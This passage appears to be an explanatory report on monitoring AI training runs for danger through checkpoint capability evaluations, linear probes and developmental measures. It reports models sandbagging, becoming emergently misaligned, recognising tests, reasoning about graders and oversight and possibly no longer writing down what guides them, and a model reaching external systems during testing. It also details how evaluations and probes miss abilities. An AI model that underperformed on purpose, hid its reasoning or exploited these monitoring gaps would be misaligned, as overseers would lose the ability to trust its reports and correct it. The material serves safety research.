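# Ways of watching a training run for danger: capability evaluations, fixed probes and developmental measures compared

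## What it means to watch a training run for danger

Monitoring a training run for danger means examining an AI model repeatedly while it is still learning, to find out whether it is acquiring abilities or tendencies that could cause serious harm. These models are large neural networks, most of them language models. Developers choose the data and the training procedure but do not write in the abilities by hand, so what a model learns can surprise them. They can monitor training by testing the model's behaviour at intervals, by reading chosen concepts from its internal activity, or by measuring how its internal structure changes without deciding beforehand what to look for.

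### How a training run proceeds

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units, and training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer mistakes on the examples it receives.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns during this stage by predicting the next piece of a text. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then prepares it for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological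 images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives a reward for good ones. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

Few developers publish the timetable of a training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one for the Allen Institute for AI's open language model with 32 billion parameters. Initial pretraining covered about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took some 44 days, mostly on 1,024 chips. Midtraining, a short stage on data selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, took another day and a half, and a stage on long documents took about one day more. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took roughly nine more days.

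During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular points. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model as it was at that point. Ettinger and colleagues released all of their checkpoints, so outsiders can trace how their model developed.

The scores of successive checkpoints show how unevenly an ability can grow. *How2Everything* (2026) tests how well language models write practical procedures, and it includes checkpoints of an earlier Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. That model scored 0.09 after 9,000 steps and 10.43 at the end of pretraining, about 920,000 steps later. Midtraining raised the score to 22.29, and post-training raised it to 27.36. More than half of the final score was therefore gained after pretraining, the longest stage. A developer who spaced tests evenly over the training data would have had few measurements from the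 period when this ability grew fastest. Scores can also fall, as the 1-billion-parameter version's did in post-training, from 6.39 to 5.96.

### Why the end of the run is too late

Testing only the finished model before release can be too late, because a capability exists as soon as the weights contain it, and other people may reach those weights before the test. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes unreleased models as valuable targets for theft, and warns that people inside a company could use them for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. It also says that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing one in public use, and may be harder. Even so, early monitoring is justified if theft could happen before anyone has measured what the weights can do, and so before anyone has decided how much protection they need.

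Models can also do damage themselves. Developers now train many of them as agents, which pursue goals by using tools, running code and sometimes reaching a network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company changed its research after two warnings. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Preliminary evidence also suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In response, OpenAI strengthened protection for model weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI stated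 in a later post, *Path to Astra*, that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as much as to deployment.

A developer who receives a warning in the middle of a training run can stop the run, isolate the model, restrict its tools or change its training. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, in which they agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

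### What a model can do and what it tends to do

"Dangerous" can describe a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do when it tries, or its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do. Much of the literature calls dispositions "propensities". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one coding model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. For example, the ability to break into a server is a capability, while breaking into one without instructions because the assigned task would go faster that way reveals a disposition.

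*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains why capabilities and propensities call for different mathematics. More capability never lowers the chance of success at a task. A standard model from psychological testing expresses this as P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A propensity, however, can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model might be offered a certain $10, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The even chance has the highest expected value, $15, but an overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising S-curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only within a band of values.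 In their experiments, which used simple multiple-choice tasks and models deliberately pushed towards one tendency or its opposite, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

Measuring a model's ability is a poor substitute for measuring its disposition, and vice versa. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability, taken from a public ranking, with how safely they behaved when harmful tools were available, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. That figure compares different companies' models, so it does not establish that ability and disposition are as weakly related within a single training run, but it gives no reason to infer a safe disposition from a high or low test score.

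The threat determines whether a model's capability, its disposition or both matter. A thief who wants a hacking tool needs only the capability, because the thief supplies the intention. Harm that a model causes unprompted requires both. A disposition can also distort the measurement of a capability. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in tests, will look less able than it is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the assessment of capabilities and of propensities as distinct tasks and describes the science of both as at an early stage. It adds that developers often discover unexpected capabilities and propensities only after a system is built and in use.

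### One imagined run

Suppose a developer trains a model for a million steps and saves a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, for a total of 100. The model gradually learns to find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that attackers exploit. Early checkpoints cannot tell a flawed program from a sound one. From checkpoint 91 onwards, the model finds enough serious flaws to exceed a threshold the developer set in advance.

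In a capability evaluation, the developer gives each checkpoint programs with known flaws and records the share that the model finds, perhaps 2% at checkpoint 30, 15% at checkpoint 80 and 50% at checkpoint 91. A fixed probe is a small classifier that the developer fits once, on an early checkpoint, to the model's activations (the numbers its units produce while they process an input). The developer then uses it at every later checkpoint to measure how strongly the activations register the concept "this code contains a flaw". A structure-agnostic measure tracks a property of the network without requiring the developer to choose a concept to look for. One example is the local learning coefficient, which reflects roughly how freely the weights can shift before the model's errors grow.

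*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) similarly distinguishes behavioural methods, which treat the model as a closed box, from concept-based methods, which search its internal representations for concepts that people have chosen. Developmental interpretability is the study of how internal mechanisms form during training, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) also includes probes on successive checkpoints in that field. The difference between a fixed probe and a structure-agnostic measure is therefore that someone chooses the probe's concept beforehand.

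### Noticing a change, naming it and being early

In the imagined run, the structure-agnostic measure might bend sharply at checkpoint 70. The developer would then know that something had changed, but the change could be an early ability to find vulnerabilities or just better French grammar. If the probe's reading rises at the same checkpoint, the developer has a possible explanation, provided that the probe still detects the concept it was trained to detect. Either signal is an early warning if it comes before checkpoint 91, because the evaluation does not show a dangerous ability until then.

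A monitoring method can detect change, identify what changed, or give warning before behaviour changes without managing all three, though people who discuss monitoring easily confuse them. Training is meant to change the network, so change is easy to detect, and most of it is harmless. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found that harmless fine-tuning data moved the internal state of two models 65% and 72% as far as matched harmful data did. A capability evaluation can identify what it finds with some precision because its designers chose the task, but it tests behaviour, so it cannot give warning before behaviour changes. It can still give warning before harm occurs in the world if its tasks are easier than the real-world ones.

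It is not yet clear whether internal signals can reliably appear before the capabilities they are meant to warn of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting the capabilities that arise during training among the field's unsolved problems. The paper finds some grounds for hope in evidence that networks learn in stages, and in experiments on synthetic data where new capabilities appeared together with abrupt changes in the path of the weights. But because the changes in those experiments appeared together, they don't show that a monitor could give warning, which requires the internal change to come first.

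### Scoring a monitor

To compare monitors, researchers label every checkpoint safe or dangerous, then count each monitor's errors. The miss rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe checkpoints that it flags. Papers usually call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate.

The imagined run has 100 checkpoints, and the last 10 are dangerous. A monitor might flag 12 checkpoints, 8 of them dangerous.

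| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The monitor misses 2 of 10 dangerous checkpoints, a miss rate of 20%. It flags 4 of 90 safe ones, a false alarm rate of about 4.4%. It classifies 94 of the 100 checkpoints correctly, only four more than a monitor that never flags anything.

When this monitor raises an alarm, there is an 8 in 12 chance, or about 67%, that the alarm is genuine. That figure depends heavily on how rare dangerous checkpoints are. If the ten dangerous checkpoints were spread over a thousand and both error rates stayed the same, the monitor would still catch 8 but would raise 44 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would be genuine. Published tests can therefore make a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. In the main test set of Nghiem and colleagues,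 217 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous, a far higher proportion than a developer would hope to find in an ordinary run.

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every dangerous checkpoint scores higher than every safe one.

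With 10 dangerous and 90 safe checkpoints, there are 900 pairs of one dangerous and one safe checkpoint. The table shows which checkpoint scored higher in 696 of them. Each of the 8 flagged dangerous checkpoints must score higher than each of the 86 unflagged safe ones, which gives 688 correctly ordered pairs. Each of the 2 missed dangerous checkpoints must score lower than each of the 4 false alarms, which gives 8 wrongly ordered pairs. The order of the other 204 pairs depends on the scores themselves, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99. A high AUROC does not guarantee a low miss rate, because the developer may have set the threshold badly.

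None of these numbers measures how early a warning comes. Lead time is the number of training steps between the monitor's alarm and the point at which the danger shows in behaviour. Suppose the monitor in the table flags checkpoints 87 to 98. Its four false alarms fall just before the model becomes dangerous, giving the developer 40,000 steps of warning. Now suppose it flags checkpoints 5, 23, 41 and 60, for no good reason, and then 93 to 100. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same, but the alarm that matters comes 20,000 steps late. A useful early warning therefore counts as a false alarm, because the checkpoint that triggered it was still labelled safe. All five false alarms that Nghiem and colleagues recorded for their best monitor in the main test came from runs that later turned dangerous.

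The labels come from behavioural tests. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous when another language model judges more than 6% of its scored answers to be misaligned. If a test fails to bring out an ability that the model already has, the checkpoint is labelled "safe", and a probe that correctly detects the ability is recorded as giving a false alarm. Sharkey and colleagues point out that no finite set of behavioural tests can capture everything a model might do in unforeseen circumstances. The reliability of every miss rate and false alarm rate therefore depends on the behavioural tests used to label the checkpoints.

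## Capability evaluations run on checkpoints

To evaluate a checkpoint, a developer loads the saved weights, gives the model tasks related to a particular danger, and counts how many it completes. Tasks such as breaking into a practice server closely resemble the real harm, so a high score on them needs little interpretation. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out.

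### From saved weights to a score

A model halfway through pretraining continues text but does not yet follow instructions, so the developer has to adapt the test or the model. If asked whether a program contains a flaw, the model may produce more questions instead of an answer, because questions often come in lists. The developer can put several solved examples before the real question, so that the most likely continuation is an answer, or word the test as unfinished sentences. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) uses unfinished sentences so that the same 240 prompts suit both base models and models trained to follow instructions. The developer can also fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on a small set of instructions and answers. The copy behaves more like a finished product, but its score also reflects the extra training, so the developer has to give every checkpoint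 the same extra training before comparing them.

The next step is elicitation, in which the developer looks for the best performance the model is capable of, because an attacker would do the same. This means trying different prompts, supplying tools and allowing repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of attempts therefore has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 20. If an attacker can check whether an exploit works, the 64% matters more than the 5%. The developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on the dangerous task itself, to see how much ability a little extra training brings out.

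The developer then runs the tasks. Multiple-choice questions need only text, but a hacking task needs a simulated network, working tools and strong isolation. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI now requires its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related work. A developer who needs a secured environment for every test cannot test a new checkpoint at short notice.

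Some tasks can be scored automatically, for example by checking whether an exploit ran. For open-ended answers, developers often use another language model as a judge. Schreiber and Goldstein's judge gave each completion a mark from 0 to 10. When a second language model marked 100 of the same completions, the two agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance). The first judge repeated 94% of its own marks on a second pass. A developer who changed judges partway through a run could therefore see the scores jump even though the model had not changed.

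Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold. Companies usually define their thresholds by real-world effects. OpenAI, for example, places a model at its "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. No test measures that directly, so someone has to decide which score on which tasks will be treated as evidence of that level of help.

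### How often developers have undertaken to test

Early company policies tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. A run that uses twice the compute with a method twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase, including during a run, and also every three months. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed, and the first of its five elements was tracking catastrophic risk through evaluations. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI was to run evaluations at least every twofold increase in effective compute. OpenAI was to fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities and test it with and without its safety measures.

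These rules use multiples of compute because abilities tend to grow with proportional increases in it. They work less well when a model improves with little extra compute. Midtraining, for instance, more than doubled the smaller Olmo model's score on practical procedures but added too little raw compute to call for a test. Effective compute should in principle include the benefit of better data, but a developer has to measure that benefit before counting it. Anthropic's three-month limit partly covered this case. For a similar reason, OpenAI added evaluations that it could run more frequently. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

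By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine committed the company to evaluating models at certain times, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. Magic and Naver committed to a timetable but not to drawing out their models' full capabilities, and a company with such a policy could test on schedule and still underestimate its model. Anthropic has since replaced its policy. Version 3.0, in effect since February 2026, relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

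OpenAI's documents from 2025 and 2026 increasingly tie testing to decisions about whether to proceed. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. The Critical rule makes testing during training necessary, because a developer who tests only the finished model cannot know when the duty began. In August 2026, after the cyber incident, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so it does not cover a checkpoint that nobody has yet put to use.

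In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack its own sandboxes, so that its engineers can find the gaps before a later version of the model does.

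OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next one. This review prevents a dangerous model from moving into wider use. How early OpenAI catches a danger within a long research stage depends on how often it tests the model during that stage.

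### What a gap between tests costs

Suppose a run grows from 1x to 100x in effective compute, and the developer tests it after each fourfold increase, at 4x, 16x and 64x. A dangerous capability appears at 17x, just after the second test. The developer discovers it at 64x, after the run has used another 47% of its total compute. If the developer tested at each doubling, it would discover the capability at 32x, after another 15%.

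Doubling the frequency of tests helps more at some points in the run than at others. The table adds a third schedule, with tests evenly spaced at 10x, 20x, 30x and so on, and assumes that every developer also tests the finished model at 100x. Each entry gives the point of discovery and the share of the run's compute used in the meantime.

| Capability appears at | Test at every fourfold increase (4 tests) | Test at every doubling (7 tests) | Test at every 10x (10 tests) |
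|---|---|---|---|
| 17x | 64x (47%) | 32x (15%) | 20x (3%) |
| 41x | 64x (23%) | 64x (23%) | 50x (9%) |
| 65x | 100x (35%) | 100x (35%) | 70x (5%) |

Both schedules based on multiples leave the last 36% of the run without a test. In the imagined run described earlier, where the model becomes dangerous at checkpoint 91 of 100, neither would reveal the danger before the end. Evenly spaced tests cover the late part of the run better but provide only one measurement in the first tenth, when abilities may be growing quickly relative to compute. A developer can combine the two kinds of schedule, but this requires more tests.

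A developer can also compensate for a gap between tests by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. Suppose the model can pass an easier version of the task with a quarter of the compute it needs for the dangerous one. In the example, it could pass the easier version at 4.25x, so the test at 16x would detect that ability before the dangerous one appeared at 17x. The margin has to be at least as large as the interval, so tests at every fourfold increase in compute need at least a fourfold margin. This works only if the developer knows how much compute separates the two tasks. Earlier models provide an estimate, but a new training method could reduce the difference.

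### What frequent testing achieved during fine-tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much a developer gains from testing throughout a run, which is rarely done. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task becomes harmful in unrelated ways. They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy of each in the same way on secure code. At each checkpoint they measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code, which is a capability, and how it completed sentences on subjects such as violence and power, which reflects its disposition.

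The runs lasted only about 40 steps. The paper gives the interval between checkpoints as five steps, but the steps it tabulates are multiples of four. Either way, one interval was about a tenth of the run. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than its twin. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, and seven of the resulting runs showed emergent misalignment.

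The table gives the last safe step in each of those seven runs, with the share of the task already learned in brackets.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | step 8 (93.3%) | step 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | step 24 (96.6%) | step 12 (75.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no significant misalignment | step 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no significant misalignment | step 32 (100%) |
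| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no significant misalignment | step 36 (98.5%) |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. Someone who tested only the finished DeepSeek-V3.1 would have found a capable but misaligned model, and might have concluded that learning the task and becoming misaligned went together. The intermediate tests showed that the checkpoint from step 8 had nearly all of the skill and no measurable misalignment. The tests gave no warning before the behaviour changed, but they narrowed the change to the interval between two checkpoints and identified a usable checkpoint the developer could return to.

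Access to checkpoints made this possible. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune without giving them intermediate checkpoints. They could not choose an earlier checkpoint, so they reduced the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) to 3% of its original value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

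The result applies less clearly to a large training run. The researchers knew what kind of misalignment to look for and could train a comparison model for every model they tested. A developer cannot pretrain a second frontier model just for comparison. How well skill can be separated from harm also depends on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the work with medical data, early stopping avoided the spread of untruthfulness in 67% of cases. They found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the training subject was closer to the misalignment. A checkpoint also counted as safe if the test found no statistically significant difference, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

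### Abilities that the test does not bring out

Schreiber and Goldstein's follow-up shows that a checkpoint can pass a test and still be unsafe. They gave the early-stopped models adversarial prompts, written to provoke bad behaviour. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated about as much as the version trained on secure code, which suggests that early stopping had worked. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B had looked safe on ordinary prompts, but on adversarial ones it behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

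The same can happen with a capability, and limited time makes it more likely. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 rule, observes that eliciting a model's full potential at each doubling of compute is neither fast nor cheap. It also argues that no small team can match what users across the internet will draw out of a model after release. A developer who tests many checkpoints may therefore have to test each one less thoroughly. A sudden rise between two scores can also be misleading, because the prompt may suit the later checkpoint better than the earlier one.

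The most direct response is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. If a small amount of training produces the ability, the developer should assume that someone who stole the weights could do the same. Fine-tuning also helps when a model deliberately underperforms, because the training rewards it for succeeding. But fine-tuning on one task reveals little about abilities that nobody chose to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in internal use that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

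Developers can also let outsiders test their models. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal resources that may include checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. More testers will find more abilities, but they still cannot prove that an ability is absent. For that reason, the commentary on OpenAI's framework calls for developers to set thresholds on the assumption that others will draw more out of a model than the testers did.

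### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

In the imagined run, the developer raises an alarm when a model finds at least 50% of the flaws in a set of programs. Suppose the set contains 50 programs with one flaw each, and a checkpoint's true success rate is 45%. It will reach 50% by chance more than one time in four. A checkpoint with a true rate of 55% will fall short about one time in five. With 1,000 programs, the 45% checkpoint would cause a false alarm only about once in a thousand tests.

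Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each test of a safe checkpoint has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and the errors are independent, testing eight safe checkpoints gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing 90 gives a 99% chance. The developer can require two alarms in a row, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% for any given pair of consecutive safe checkpoints but delays a genuine warning by one testing interval.

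Adding more test items does not remove all the noise, because a model's performance also fluctuates during training. Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI studied this in *Signal and Noise* (2025), using 30 benchmarks and 375 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They defined a benchmark's signal as its ability to separate better models from worse ones, and its noise as its sensitivity to random variation between training steps. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were more reliable when researchers used small models to make decisions about larger ones.

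Heineman and colleagues also found that developers can improve the ratio by averaging results over neighbouring checkpoints or leaving out the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure, such as the probability the model gives to the correct text, often helps too. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 30% has improved, even if it still chooses a wrong answer and its accuracy stays at zero. These measures suit questions with known answers better than long hacking tasks, where many different sequences of actions can succeed. Averaging smooths out random movement, but it also makes a real, sudden change appear smaller and later.

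Results also vary between runs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's table, the last safe step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one random seed and 12 with the other, although the model and the data were the same. Three of their models showed significant misalignment with only one of the two seeds. A developer therefore cannot reuse a trial run's safe stopping point in the next run without testing again.

### Tests that run out of range

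A test distinguishes between checkpoints only while its tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. In the standard model of test performance introduced earlier, P = σ(a(θ − b)), if the sharpness a is 1 and a model's ability θ equals the task's difficulty b, a one-unit rise in ability raises its chance of success from 50% to 73%. If its ability starts four units above the difficulty, the same rise takes its chance from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a test of 100 tasks, the first change would usually be visible, but the second would be too small to distinguish from noise.

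A test can also be too hard for early checkpoints. The Olmo model that scored close to zero early in pretraining may have been learning a great deal that the test could not detect, because the model was not yet producing usable procedures. When such a model's score rises, the jump may occur more because the model has reached the range the test can measure than because the model has suddenly changed.

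The upper limit has become a practical problem for frontier models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR said on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If two successive checkpoints both exceeded the limit, the test could not show whether the second was much more capable.

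When a model reaches the ceiling of a test, developers can write harder tasks, but these take time to prepare because someone has to establish how long a skilled person needs for them. Tasks that take days are also slow to run on every checkpoint. Until better tests exist, a developer can treat a result at the ceiling as a failure to rule out danger. OpenAI's precautions with Astra followed similar reasoning. This caution protects against the danger, but the developer still learns little about how quickly the model is improving.

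### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and this tendency can grow during the run that the test is meant to monitor. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on part of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They gave successive checkpoints alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and examined the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The share of samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment exercises.

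OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) returns to this run. On capability evaluations, awareness of being in an alignment test stayed at zero throughout. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model solving a hard engineering problem has little reason to think that its alignment is being tested. The paper therefore also measures a broader behaviour, "metagaming", which it defines as reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lie outside the story of the task, including speculation about hidden tests or how a scorer works. Metagaming increased on both capability and alignment evaluations. Longer reasoning does not explain this, because metagaming also increased in a setting where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

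Recognising a test does not always change the result. In several of the alignment settings, the rate of bad behaviour stayed high while metagaming increased. A test in which the model learns that scoring above a certain level will block its deployment is more worrying for capability evaluations. References to evaluation increased during training in this version, but not in one where a *low* score would block deployment. The final o3 acted in a misaligned way in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of this stage of reinforcement learning. If a model underperforms only occasionally, a developer can recover much of its real ability by taking the best of several attempts, but this would not work if the model underperformed every time.

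The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which this would block the run. They also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not reward reasoning that merely looks acceptable. Both measures depend on the model continuing to write down what it notices. In one setting that gave o3 an incentive to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of the reinforcement learning stage and deployment, and written metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped mentioning considerations that still guided it. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

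## Fixed probes tracked through training

A capability evaluation scores only what appears in a model's answers. A model that underperforms on purpose, or no longer writes down what it detects about a test, may still process that information internally. A developer can use a probe to look for it. Probing is also quick, because the model only has to process a text, not finish a task. But training keeps changing the activations that the probe reads.

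### How to fit a linear probe

When a language model reads a text, every layer produces a list of numbers for each token. A researcher picks one layer and one token, often the last, and treats its numbers as a vector h, which has several thousand entries in a model with 7 billion parameters. A linear probe turns this vector into a single score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is another vector of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the probe flags the text.

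To find w and b, the developer needs labelled examples. In the imagined run, these could be several hundred programs, half of them containing a security flaw. The developer runs the checkpoint on each program and records h. The simplest choice for w is the difference of means, which is the average activation for flawed programs minus the average for sound ones. The developer then sets b so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages. Another common method, logistic regression, fits w and b together so that the scores predict the labels as well as possible. With either method, the developer checks the probe on examples that weren't used to fit it.

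A fixed probe keeps the same w and b at every later checkpoint. For a refitted probe, the developer repeats the whole procedure on each checkpoint. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) calls these "frozen" and "refit" probes. A fixed probe shows whether the information is still where the probe first found it, while a refitted probe shows whether a linear probe can find it in that layer at all.

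### A shift and a rotation

An example with two numbers per activation shows how the fixed probe can fail while the activations still contain the information. Suppose the second column of the table lists an early checkpoint's activations for two flawed programs and two sound ones. The average is (3, 2) for the flawed programs and (1, 2) for the sound ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0) and the probe is 2h₁ − 4, where h₁ is the first number. The probe scores both flawed programs +2 and both sound programs −2.

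| Program | Early checkpoint | Score | After a shift | Score | After a rotation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed A | (3, 1) | +2 | (0, 2) | −4 | (−1, 3) | −6 |
| Flawed B | (3, 3) | +2 | (0, 4) | −4 | (−3, 3) | −10 |
| Sound C | (1, 1) | −2 | (−2, 2) | −8 | (−1, 1) | −6 |
| Sound D | (1, 3) | −2 | (−2, 4) | −8 | (−3, 1) | −10 |

In the shift, further training moves every activation by (−3, +1). The two groups are as far apart as before, but all four scores are now negative, so the fixed probe flags nothing. The flawed programs still score higher than the sound ones, so the AUROC is still 1 and a developer can repair the probe by changing b from −4 to +2. Someone who watched only the number of alarms would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented flaws.

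In the rotation, the activations turn by 90 degrees around the origin. The second number now separates the groups perfectly, but the probe still uses the first, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. Changing b cannot fix this, so the developer needs to refit the probe to get a new w. A uniform shift alone cannot explain a fall in a fixed probe's AUROC, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged.

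### What a changed score can mean

The probe's average score may rise between two checkpoints for several reasons. The model may have come to represent flaws more strongly. Its activations may have shifted for unrelated reasons, raising the scores of sound programs too. Or the developer may have run the probe on different texts, which happens easily in reinforcement learning if those texts are the model's own outputs, because the outputs change as the model does.

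Using the same labelled texts at every checkpoint rules out a change in the inputs as the reason a fixed probe fails. Refitting the probe at the checkpoint where it fails helps to narrow down the remaining causes. If the refitted probe works, the representation has moved. If it also fails, the model has lost the information or now stores it in a form that no linear probe can read.

Sometimes a probe's accuracy falls because training has changed what the model treats as true. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that described an invented version of the world. They had fitted truth probes on the unmodified models, and then applied them to statements about whether various things exist. On Qwen3-14B, the AUROC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the model's answers had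 also changed. For example, it now gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The AUROC may have fallen because the probe was correctly detecting the model's confusion about what was real.

Llama-3.3-70B also distinguished less sharply between real and fictional things after the fine-tuning. Before it, the model gave real things a probability of existing about 87 percentage points higher than fictional ones, and afterwards only 50 points higher. Yet the fixed probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, so a stable AUROC is weak evidence that a model's beliefs have stayed the same.

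### Following concepts through 360 checkpoints

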